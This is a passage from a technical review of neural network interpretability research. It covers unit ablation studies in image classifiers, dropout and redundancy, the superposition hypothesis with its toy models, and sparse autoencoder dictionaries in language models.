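The 23-point drop for youth hostels adds 23/365 = 0.06 points to the average drop across all 365 classes, and the 15-point drop for bedrooms adds 15/365 = 0.04. With 200 test images per class, the network correctly classifies 46 fewer youth hostel images and 30 fewer bedroom images, out of 73,000 images in total. Even if removing a unit took one class from 100% to zero and left the others unchanged, it would lower overall accuracy by only 0.27 points.

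Averaging over classes also affects which units look important. Suppose that removing unit A lowers accuracy by half a point in every class, while removing unit B lowers it by 50 points in a single class. The overall drop is 0.5 points for A and 0.14 for B, so A seems more than three times as important. A unit that helps every class a little is likely to have low class selectivity. A ranking by overall damage therefore tends to put unselective units at the top, even when selective ones are essential to their own classes.

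Zhou and colleagues found, as Morcos and colleagues had, that removing selective units reduced overall accuracy less than removing less selective ones. But the more selective a unit was, the more its removal reduced accuracy on the class it affected most. How closely a unit matched a visual concept also predicted this drop, though less strongly, perhaps because units that match concepts contribute to several classes.

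Averaging explains much less of the result on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have only ten classes. A 50-point drop in accuracy on one class would lower overall accuracy by 5 points. Morcos and colleagues also measured loss, which can rise even when no answers change. Many of their selective units still had almost no effect, so the reply from Zhou and colleagues does not fully account for the weak correlation on MNIST or the negative one on CIFAR-10.

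### How common such specialists are

Other units behaved like the bed unit. Zhou and colleagues plotted results for three convolutional layers of the scene network, and removing any single unit in those layers lowered overall accuracy by less than one point. But for more than half of the units in conv5, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, and the largest drop was 50 points. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls, for example, lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points and also reduced it on fountains and hot springs.

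The largest drop among 365 classes will be above zero by chance alone. If removing a unit changed the outcome for ten of the 200 images in each class, with gains and losses equally likely, the worst class would typically lose about 4 points. For more than half of the units, the largest drop was over 10 points, which is hard to explain by chance, but comparing the units with other directions is a better check.

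Zhou and colleagues made this comparison by rotating the layer at random and then removing the new axes one at a time. To remove a direction **v** of length 1, one subtracts the activation vector's component along it:

**a**′ = **a** − (**v** · **a**)**v**

Removing a single unit sets it to zero and leaves the others unchanged, while removing a random direction, obtained by rotating the axes, changes every unit a little. In both AlexNet and the more recent ResNet18, removing a unit did more damage to the worst-hit class than removing a random direction did. Removing a unit also reduced overall accuracy more, but the difference was tiny.

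The earlier count of detectors along random axes depended on Broden's vocabulary. The ablation test needs only the scene classes that the network was trained to recognise, and its results support a similar conclusion, that the units are better than arbitrary directions. Neither test compares the units with the best direction for any concept or class.

Zhou and colleagues also tried to predict which class would lose the most accuracy when a unit was removed. They trained a simple classifier on the units of three AlexNets and tested it on the units of two others. The classifier chose the right class 38.7% of the time when it used how well each unit matched visual concepts, and 38.1% of the time when it used class selectivity. Random guessing among the 365 classes would be right about 0.3% of the time. A unit's responses therefore predict the most affected class much better than chance, but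 most of the predictions were wrong.

### Removing units in groups

A network may still recognize a class after losing one unit because other units can do the same job. To test this, Zhou and colleagues removed conv5 units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal would most reduce accuracy on a given class. On average, removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 percentage points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, which was most of the original accuracy. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference.

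Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, ran a similar test on a VGG-16 trained on scenes, whose last convolutional layer has 512 units. They ranked the units on training images and measured the damage from removing them on held-out images, so chance features of the test images could not influence the ranking. For each class, they measured how well the network distinguished it from all the others, where chance is 50%. The four most important units for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

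| Units removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for the class | 64.0% | Not given |
| The 20 most important for the class | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other classes behaved similarly. Removing a class's 20 most important units reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

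Twenty units are enough for most of the network's ability to recognize one class, and few other classes depend on those units. The code is local for snow and trees but distributed for ski resorts, which fits Plaut and McClelland's earlier point that whether a code is local depends on what it encodes. Bau and colleagues also found that the units most important to many classes matched visual concepts better than units important to one class or none. This supports the suspicion that class selectivity misses the most interpretable units, because a good tree detector is useful for many kinds of scene.

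Some units matter to nearly everything a network does. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, looked for such units among the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet. They scored each filter by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. Calculating it exactly would mean removing all the filters, adding them back in every possible order, and averaging how much accuracy rises when the given filter is added. They estimated this average from a sample of orders.

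The advantage of Shapley values over removing one unit at a time is clearest when two units are copies. Suppose a network scores 80% with either or both copies of a wheel detector, and 50% with neither. Removing one copy leaves accuracy at 80%, so both look useless. Starting with neither, the first copy added raises accuracy by 30 points and the second adds nothing. Each copy comes first in half of the possible orders, so its Shapley value, the average gain from adding it, is 15 points.

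Removing the ten filters with the highest values reduced Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change it. More of the 100 most valuable filters were in early layers, which fits the finding that ablation does most damage there. Ghorbani and Zou then excluded the filters that contributed most to overall accuracy and looked for filters that mattered to particular classes. Removing ten of these for the class "carousel" reduced accuracy on that class to 20%, and removing 20 reduced it to 8%, while the network's overall accuracy stayed about the same. Scoring filters by their contribution to overall accuracy can therefore miss those that matter mainly to particular classes.

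Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, removed much larger groups of units, which they chose by what the units respond to rather than by how much damage their removal does. They used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet pictures without labels. They identified units selective for faces, bodies, scenes or written words, using the kind of test pictures that neuroscientists use to find face areas in the brain. They then set all the units of one type to zero throughout the network. To measure recognition, they trained a linear classifier on the network's second-to-last layer for the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

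The damage was different for each group. Removing the face units lowered accuracy on the ten worst-hit classes by an average of 53.2 points, but removing the scene units raised accuracy on those same classes by 2.4 points. The classifier was counted as correct if the right class was among its top five answers. Prince and colleagues chose the ten classes on one set of images and measured the damage on another, which guards against selecting classes that were worst hit only by chance. Removing random groups of the same size produced no such pattern. The units therefore have distinct functions, which emerged without any training on categories.

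But the groups' functions did not closely match their names. ImageNet has no "face" class, and the classes harmed most by removing the face units included several dog breeds, as well as seat belts and cradles, which often appear with people. Removing the word units damaged the recognition of insects, possibly because those units respond to thin lines in general.

*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports similar effects in a network that recognises sounds. Zeroing class-specific neurons affected individual classes more than zeroing random neurons did. Accuracy sometimes rose, as it did for country and pop music, perhaps because the network had been relying too heavily on those neurons.

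### How dropout changes the answer

The damage also depends on how the network was trained. Dropout sets a random share of units to zero at each training step, so the network has to learn to work without any particular unit. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to half of conv5's units, removing a single unit after training did much less damage to the worst-hit class, and Network Dissection found far fewer interpretable units in the layer. Accuracy was 2% lower than in the ordinary network, and units in the previous layer, conv4, became more important to single classes, as if the specialisation had moved back a layer.

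Morcos and colleagues found that dropout protects a network against the removal of units only up to a point. Networks trained with dropout on MNIST kept nearly all their accuracy until the share of removed units reached the share dropped in training. Beyond that, those trained on shuffled labels deteriorated quickly. The researchers had expected this, because a network can withstand dropout during training by storing copies of the same information in just enough units. Ghorbani and Zou also found that dropout made a small face-recognition network more robust, but removing its 30 most valuable filters still destroyed its performance.

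Two networks can do the same task about equally well but differ greatly in how much they depend on single units. A result for one AlexNet may therefore reflect its training as much as how networks represent beds.

### What a small effect can mean

When removing a unit has almost no effect, at least four explanations are possible, and they have different implications for how the network encodes concepts.

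| Explanation | What the unit does | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Carries information that other units also carry | Remove the other units with it |
| Distributed code | Makes a small contribution to a large sum | Remove many contributors and see whether the damage builds up |
| Narrow specialist | Matters greatly to a few classes | Measure the damage to each class separately |
| Unused unit | Responds to images, but later layers ignore it | Remove it in many combinations |

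The first two are hard to tell apart in practice, because removing a group of units does damage in either case. They differ in whether one remaining member of the group can do the job alone.

*Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) shows that redundancy and prunability are separate properties. In the paper, a unit is redundant if its responses are a weighted sum of other units' responses, and prunable if removing it leaves the network's answers the same. In one construction, a layer has two copies of a unit with response u, and the next layer must receive a total of u. With weights of 1 and 0 on the copies, the second copy is both redundant and prunable. With weights of 5.5 and −4.5, the total is still u, but removing the second copy changes it to 5.5u, and removing the first changes it to −4.5u. Both units now look essential, although they carry the same information. A large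 effect from removing a unit therefore doesn't show that only that unit encodes something.

Casper and colleagues varied the width of several image networks from a quarter of the usual width to four times the usual width. In most cases, doubling the width more than doubled the number of prunable units or redundant units, and often both. In AlexNet, how they set the initial weights determined which type became more common. Results from removing single units may therefore be least informative in wide networks, where many units have little individual effect for reasons unrelated to any concept.

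Classes also differ in how much they depend on single units. *Linking in Style* (2024) changed each of the 2,048 units in a late layer of ResNet-50, generated an image to match the new activations, and recorded how the network classified it. Some units changed the probability of just one class by more than 0.15 on average, and a few did so for several classes. Other classes, such as Border Collie, were not affected by any single unit. The network may recognise Border Collies from many weak clues or from several copies of a strong one, but this test does not distinguish between the two.

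### Training networks to be less selective

Redundancy led one of the original authors to abandon ablation. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, argue that removing a unit from a finished network can only show how a network copes with losing something it was trained to have. It cannot show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. They therefore trained networks to have more or less selectivity, by adding a term to the loss:

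loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

Training reduces the loss, so a negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it. Twenty copies of each network were trained at each setting.

| Network and images | Change in average selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.22 | From 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
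| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Cut by a factor of about 2.5 | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Cut by a factor of about 20 | Down about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Cut by a factor of 5 | Down 0.5 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Cut by a factor of 10 | Down about 1 point |

Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength they tried. With α at 5, ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%. They conclude that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance, and sometimes hinders it.

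This is much stronger evidence than ablation that networks can work without class-selective units, but ordinary networks may still use them. As in the 2018 study, the experiment concerns selectivity for classes, so the less selective networks could still have had excellent wheel or fur detectors.

A network could also satisfy the new term by rotating its class information away from the units. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos compared layers using a measure that ignores rotations, and found that the less selective networks differed more from ordinary networks than from each other. They also searched each layer for the rotation that would make its axes as selective as possible. The highest selectivity they could find fell as they discouraged selectivity more strongly, so the training had reduced selectivity overall rather than just rotating it away from the units.

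The last two convolutional layers were an exception. In these layers, the best rotation was about as selective however strongly Leavitt and Morcos discouraged selectivity in single units. They suggest that being close to the output limits what the extra term can do. The result also means that, near the output, making units less selective may partly move class information into combinations of units. The same information would then lie along units in one network and along other directions in another, with little difference in accuracy.

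### Selective units early in training

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, investigated why networks learn so many selective units if they can manage without them. They divided ResNet-50 into four successive modules and followed it through training on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch (the first pass through the training images). It then fell within a few epochs and settled at a lower level in the first three modules, but stayed high in the last.

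They removed units at different points in training, either in random order or starting with the most selective, and repeated this on ten networks. In the first and third modules, removing the selective units did more damage in early epochs than later, and the trend was less clear in the second. But in these three modules, random removal did more damage than selective removal at every epoch. In the last module, removing the selective units did more damage than removing random ones throughout training. The last module provides the information for the final decision, so it makes sense for class-selective units to matter there.

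Ranadive and colleagues then used the method of Leavitt and Morcos to suppress selectivity in the first three modules, with α at −20. Suppressing it from the start of training impaired accuracy, and the network never caught up while the suppression continued. When they waited until epoch 5, or even just one epoch, the network did almost as well as an ordinary one. They conclude that selective units are crucial during the first epoch and that those left in a finished network are remnants of that period. They speculate that the units offer a crude shortcut, because early and late layers are unusually similar at this stage.

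The explanation for this timing is less certain. At the start of training on 1,000 classes, the ordinary classification loss is about 6.9 if the network is guessing. With α at −20, an average selectivity of 0.5 would add 10 to that loss, so the first epoch of training might mainly reduce selectivity instead of improving classification. An α of −1 made little difference even from the start, and encouraging selectivity in the early epochs also hurt performance, so any strong additional demand might be harmful at this stage. A comparison with an equally strong penalty on something unrelated to classes would help settle this. When the suppression was switched off after four epochs, the network had recovered by about epoch 20.

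### Reliance on units and encoding in directions

Ablation shows what a network relies on, which neither top images nor fitted vectors can establish. But quite different codes can produce the same pattern of damage. In the two-unit layer from the start, dogs raise both units, while wheels raise unit 1 and lower unit 2. The next layer might report a dog when the sum of the units is above 5, and a wheel when unit 1 minus unit 2 is above 1. If unit 1 is set to zero, the sum never exceeds 3 and the difference is always negative, so the network misses every dog and every wheel. If unit 2 is set to zero, the network misses every dog and reports a wheel in every photograph. Each unit is essential to both concepts because both concepts lie along combinations of the two units.

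The bed unit was also essential to more than one class, but apparently for a different reason. It seems to detect beds, which both youth hostels and bedrooms contain. Removing a unit can therefore damage several classes either because the unit takes part in several concepts or because it represents one concept that those classes share. Telling these apart requires looking at what the unit responds to, which involves the same difficulties with top images and labelled collections as before.

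Small effects from removing a single unit are also weak evidence for directions. A concept spread evenly over 100 units would survive the loss of any one of them, but so would a concept with two identical dedicated units. A more direct test would fit a vector for "bed", remove that direction from the activations, and compare the damage with that from removing the bed unit. Morcos and colleagues included weighted combinations of units in their definition of a single direction, but the only combinations removed in these experiments were the random ones Zhou and colleagues used as a baseline.

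## The superposition argument and sparse dictionary learning

The tests on units and directions examined one concept at a time, and none of them could show how many concepts a layer represents. Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022 that real networks represent more features than they have units, and that this superposition explains why so many units are hard to interpret. They wrote of "features" instead of concepts because a network may represent properties that people have no name for. They tentatively defined a feature as a property of the input that would reliably have its own unit in a large enough network.

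### The steps of the argument

1. A network represents each feature by a direction. The activation vector is the sum of the directions of all the active features, each multiplied by the feature's strength.
2. There are more useful features than the layer has units.
3. Each input contains only a few of them. Most positions in most photographs show no dog's head, for example.
4. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n.
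5. Because the directions are not quite perpendicular, each active feature slightly changes the readings for the others. A nonlinearity such as the ReLU can set these small false readings to zero.
6. The features cannot all have their own units, so many units respond to several unrelated things. Such units are polysemantic.
7. If every activation vector is a sum of a few directions from one long list, an algorithm may be able to recover the list from the activation vectors alone.

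The features have to be sparse because each active feature can interfere with reading the others. In a layer with 256 units, like conv5, two random directions of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 1/16, positive or negative. If the next layer reads feature A by taking the dot product of the activation vector with A's direction, one other active feature of strength 1 shifts the reading by about 0.06. Shifts from several features partly cancel, so four of them shift it by about √4/16 = 0.13, and 64 by about 0.5. With 256, the shift is about 1, as much as A itself would cause. When A is absent, the reading therefore almost never exceeds a cutoff of 0.5 if four other features are active, but it does so almost a third of the time if 256 are.

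It is mathematically certain that a high-dimensional space has room for many more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. The other steps of the argument are empirical. We can only find out by examining networks whether training makes them represent more features than they have units, and whether they represent those features as directions.

### Three features in two dimensions

Two units can represent three features if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart: **d₁** = (1, 0), **d₂** = (−0.5, 0.87) and **d₃** = (−0.5, −0.87). Each feature's reading is again a dot product.

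| Active features | Activation vector | Readings for features 1, 2 and 3 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 only | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the ReLU removes the false readings for the other two, so the active feature's reading is exact. When two are active, each halves the other's reading. When all three are active, they cancel out, and the layer looks the same as when none are active.

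The alternative is to give features 1 and 2 an axis each, leave out feature 3, and always guess its average value. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others, and has strength 1 when active. The average squared error is then 1.5p² + 1.5p³ for the triangle and p(1 − p) for the layer that leaves out feature 3. The two are equal at p = 1/3. At p = 0.05 the triangle's error is 0.004, about a twelfth of the other layer's, but at p = 0.5 it is 0.56 against 0.25. Without the ReLU, the triangle would have a larger error than the other layer at every p. Superposition therefore reduces error only when features are rare enough and a nonlinearity removes some of the interference between them.

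### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to see whether training produces such arrangements. The input **x** is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

**h** = W**x**

**x**′ = ReLU(Wᵀ**h** + **b**)

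Column i of the matrix W, written **W**ᵢ, is the direction for feature i. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance Iᵢ:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

A version without the ReLU learned the m most important features and ignored the others. With the ReLU, the result depended on how sparse the features were. In one experiment, the network had to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, it kept only the two most important, at right angles. At 80% sparsity it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

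The reason is visible in the loss. For the version without the ReLU, it has roughly the form

L ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖**W**ᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(**W**ⱼ · **W**ᵢ)²

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as they interfere. This network never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions. With the ReLU, and a single feature active at full strength, the interference term becomes ReLU(**W**ⱼ · **W**ᵢ + bⱼ)². If the bias bⱼ is zero, this term is zero for any two directions at an obtuse angle, so features arranged in triangles or opposite pairs do not interfere. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the ReLU would not remove their positive dot product of about 0.31. The trained network reduces this interference with a slightly negative bias and lengthens its weight vectors to compensate.

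To measure how much room each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues divide the squared length of its direction by the total overlap of all the directions with it, including its own. In the triangle, this is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3 of a dimension. An opposite pair gives each feature 1/2 and a pentagon 2/5. When they put 400 equally important features into 30 dimensions and varied the sparsity, the features clustered at fractions like these. In other small models, features that always occurred together tended to be at right angles, and those that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

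The toy model shows that superposition can arise through ordinary training. But the experimenters made the features sparse and more numerous than the network's dimensions, and trained the network to preserve all of them, so the model is not evidence that real networks face the same conditions. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks, and suspect the geometry is partly specific to their setup.

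### Polysemantic units in an image network

The word "superposition" had already appeared in work on InceptionV1, another name for GoogLeNet. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in that network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. It is the cat, fox and car unit from *Feature Visualization*. Images generated to activate it contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which suggests that it isn't detecting a shape that cats and cars share. Units like this make a network hard to trace. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another with five, the weight between them could reflect any of 25 pairings.

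Olah and colleagues also followed a car feature from one layer to the next by reading the weights. In a middle layer, one unit detects cars from windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no such unit and spreads the car feature over several units that mostly detect dogs. They infer that the network had separated cars from dogs and then mixed them again, and they suggest that this saves units for more important tasks. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still distinguish them.

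This is better evidence than a set of images that strongly activate a unit, because it shows where the unit's responses come from. But it covers only one feature in one network, and finding a car feature spread across dog units does not show that the layer has more features than units. The explanation that training produced this arrangement because it saves units is a guess.

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, show another InceptionV1 unit, which seems to respond to dog noses, metal poles and perhaps boats. Their copy of the network used batch normalisation, unlike the original. Polysemantic units may be more common in that copy, since Zhou and colleagues had found fewer concept detectors in a network trained with batch normalisation. Language models also have polysemantic units, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*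 cites a study of a small language model in which units responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns.

Superposition implies polysemantic units, but units can also be polysemantic without superposition, as the dog-and-wheel layer shows. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives another example, in which a network has a single unit that is either on or off. One of four equally likely features, A, B, C or D, is present, and each predicts a different next word. If the unit fires only for A, the next word is determined when A is present, but three words are equally likely the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 = 0.82. If the unit fires for A and B, two words are always equally likely, and the loss is ln 2 = 0.69. Training would therefore favour the polysemantic unit, even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues had tried to build language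 models free of superposition by making their activations extremely sparse, but the units remained polysemantic.

### Learning a dictionary of directions

To recover features from superposition, one looks for a list of directions **d**ᵢ, the dictionary, such that each activation vector is close to a weighted sum of a few of them:

**a** ≈ Σᵢ cᵢ**d**ᵢ, with most cᵢ equal to zero

The list has more entries than there are units, so many different sets of coefficients would give the same **a**. Sparsity makes one of them preferable. The technique is older than deep learning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that neuroscientists used it in the 1990s to break photographs into basic patterns, which resembled what cells in the visual cortex respond to.

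Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, learn the dictionary with a small network that has one hidden layer:

**c** = ReLU(M**a** + **b**)

**â** = Mᵀ**c**

loss = ‖**a** − **â**‖² + α‖**c**‖₁

Each row of M is one dictionary direction. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, which is α times the sum of the coefficients. The penalty uses the sum because the number of non-zero coefficients, though a more direct measure of sparsity, does not change when a non-zero coefficient changes slightly, so it provides no gradient for training. Every row of M has length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the directions to compensate.

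The penalty can lead a dictionary to list more directions than the layer has features. In the triangle, features 1 and 2 together produce the activation vector (0.5, 0.87). Describing it as **d₁** + **d₂** incurs a penalty of 2α. But this vector has length 1, so a spare fourth direction pointing the same way could describe it with a penalty of α. If the two features often occur together, training favours a separate entry for the combination, even though the layer has only three features.

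### First results in language models

Cunningham and colleagues trained autoencoders on two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They worked mainly on the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer takes as input and adds to. To score a direction, they had GPT-4 describe what the texts that activated it had in common. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict activations on further text, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

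With 150 features from each method, the dictionary directions scored far higher on average than single units, random directions and the directions found by two older statistical methods, principal and independent component analysis. Their lead shrank in deeper layers. By layer 4 they scored about the same as the directions from independent component analysis, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage. Individual scores varied a lot. The first five features in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

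The directions also affected the model's output. Given a sentence such as "Alice gave a snack to", the model must supply the right name. Changing the activations along dictionary directions moved its answer towards another name with fewer edits than changing them along principal components. But the dictionaries failed to capture a good deal of the information in the activations. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with their reconstruction, perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing among.

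Single units scored no better than random directions, but as with BERT, this is weak evidence about image networks, because they apply a ReLU to each unit. Dictionaries with fewer directions than the layer has units were about as interpretable as larger ones, although they reconstructed the activations less accurately. Finding directions that are easier to interpret than units therefore does not by itself show that a layer represents more features than it has units.

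Bricken and colleagues studied the 512 ReLU units in a one-layer language model, where single units should be easier to interpret. Even so, one of these units responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on 8 billion activation vectors and examined one with 4,096 directions in detail. They report that its typical direction was interpretable, that several directions had specific effects on the output and matched no single unit, and that the directions together explained a substantial part of what the layer did. They deliberately used a fairly weak algorithm because a stronger one might recover features from the activations that the model could not access. They remained agnostic about whether a model really consists of such features or the features are only a convenient description.

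### Dictionaries that differ between runs and sizes

Three years later, Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. They point out that dictionary learning can find interpretable features even without superposition. A plausible description of a feature is not strong evidence either, since autoencoders trained on untrained networks can also produce features with plausible descriptions.

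If a layer had one true list of features, dictionaries trained from different random starting points should contain the same directions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the directions of two such dictionaries one to one. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine was at least 0.7 for both the weights that detect the feature and the weights that reconstruct it. The shared fraction was 42% for dictionaries of 32,768 directions trained on a layer of Pythia-160M, and 30% for dictionaries of 131,072 directions trained on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the directions in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

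Many of the unshared directions had good descriptions, so a single run misses features that a person would recognise. The overlap was higher for autoencoders with the penalty that Cunningham and colleagues used than for TopK, a newer type that keeps only the k largest coefficients. Overlap also increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activation space rather than a list of the features a model actually uses.

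In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 directions, on one layer of GPT-2 to examine which directions fail to reappear across runs. On average, a direction reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most directions reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. This average is much higher than Paulo and Belrose found, though the two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules.

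The stable directions also mattered much more for the reconstruction and for predicting the next word. Gerasimov and colleagues found this even though they removed four times as many unstable directions as stable ones, to allow for the unstable ones being active less often. The descriptions of unstable directions more often mentioned fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Taken together, however, the unstable directions from one run covered much the same region of the activation space as those from another, so the runs seem to differ in the axes within that region.

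The triangle shows how that can happen. Suppose part of an activation can be any point in a plane, and one run produces a dictionary with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Another run might produce directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either dictionary can represent every point in the plane using at most two directions with positive coefficients. But each direction is 60 degrees from its nearest match in the other dictionary, a cosine of only 0.5, so the test would show no matches.

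A dictionary's size also affects which directions it contains. Barez and colleagues describe how a direction for "bank" in a small dictionary may split into "investment bank" and "river bank" in a larger one. In another failure, a specific direction takes over part of a general one. For example, a direction that seems to detect words starting with "s" may not activate on "short" because "short" has its own direction. This is again the side effect of the sparsity penalty, and it makes the general direction an unreliable detector.

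### Curves, surfaces and changes of scale

The argument's first step is the most disputed. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which directions are the best representation of every feature, from a weak version, in which they are the best representation of some features. Fitted vectors and sparse autoencoders support the weak version. The standard example against the strong version is again the circle of weekdays. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found a similar circle for months and showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the two circles to add days to a weekday or months to a month.

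*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports similar shapes for ages, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. Colours lie on a curved surface, and hue changes around it. When the team gradually moved an activation from the centre of "Wednesday" to the centre of "Thursday", the model's predictions changed smoothly, so the shape has some effect on behaviour.

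The sum of directions can be generalized to a sum of points, each on its own curve or surface, with a single direction as the simplest case. Most of the superposition argument still applies, because the shapes together need more dimensions than the layer has and each input involves only a few of the shapes. An autoencoder can represent such a shape with a small fixed group of directions that spans all of it, or with many directions that each cover one patch. Bhalla and colleagues found that real autoencoders mix the two, so the shape is rarely visible in any single direction. They argue that this explains why dictionaries differ between runs, and why changing one direction often fails to steer a model, since the change pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it.

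The weekday circle is itself in dispute. In ordinary text, some activations for weekdays appear to lie between two days. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tests whether they have moved around the circle or whether the surrounding words have shifted them. It takes tens of thousands of passages that end in a weekday and replaces that day with each of the others, keeping the context the same. If the days are separate spokes, as in the title, a direction for each day may describe them well enough after all.

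Black and colleagues raised another objection, using the image network InceptionV1. If a direction stood for a feature and its length only for the feature's strength, multiplying all the activations in a layer by the same number should change the network's confidence but not its answer. When they did this, the network's answer changed from cougar to cheetah. Larger activations push some later units over their cutoffs and others under, which changes the directions in later layers. They propose studying the regions of activation space within which no ReLU switches on or off, because the network is exactly linear inside each region. However, there are an enormous number of regions, and they concede that directions have explained a good deal. Their result seems to limit the range of strengths over which a direction keeps its meaning, which is a smaller problem for dictionary learning than the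 curves are.

### Sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

Results on practical tasks are mixed. Bhalla and colleagues cite successes in debugging deployed models and in suggesting biological markers from a model of epigenetic data. *Position* (2025) recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts. The method suits these uses because nobody has to supply labels or decide in advance what to look for, and finding one useful direction is a success even if the dictionary is incomplete.

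Barez and colleagues say that when the concept is known beforehand, fitted classifiers and other supervised methods may be more reliable than sparse dictionary learning. For a concept such as "wheel", which Broden already labels, their advice would favour a fitted vector over a learned dictionary. They also report that better reconstruction at the same sparsity, the usual measure of progress, does not reliably improve results on the tasks people care about. One remedy under study retrains the language model together with its autoencoder and forces the dictionary directions to be nearly perpendicular, so that each activation has only one sparse description. But a dictionary for the retrained model may not describe the original.

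## Which steps of the superposition argument the vision work already had

Most of the ideas in the superposition argument had been published before Elhage and colleagues assembled it in 2022. The table compares the argument's seven steps with the studies of image classifiers from 2013 to 2019. A step counts as missing if none of the classifier studies described so far contains it.

| Step | Status in the classifier studies | Closest work |
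|---|---|---|
| 1. Features are directions, and an activation vector is their weighted sum | Directions tested, the sum not | Szegedy and colleagues; Fong and Vedaldi; Kim and colleagues |
| 2. There are more useful features than units | Stated, not tested | Fong and Vedaldi |
| 3. Each input contains only a few features | Known about images, but not used in any argument | Fong and Vedaldi |
| 4. A layer has room for many nearly perpendicular directions | Missing | None |
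| 5. Active features interfere, and a nonlinearity can remove the interference | Missing | None |
| 6. Many units respond to unrelated things | Observed | Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues; *Feature Visualization* |
| 7. An algorithm can find the directions without labels | Partly, by clustering | Wang and colleagues |

The vision work had only part of the first step, which is that an activation vector is a sum with one term per active feature. Researchers had plenty of evidence that a weighted combination of units can detect a concept, but a good detector does not show that the vector is such a sum. When Fong and Vedaldi did arithmetic with "grass", "blue" and "green", they added detector weights, not parts of an image's activation vector. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* came closer. Elhage and colleagues cite its interface as an example of splitting the activations for a dog's head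 into parts such as a floppy ear, golden fur and a snout. But those parts are single units, so the result is readable only where each unit responds to a single concept.

### Net2Vec's counting argument

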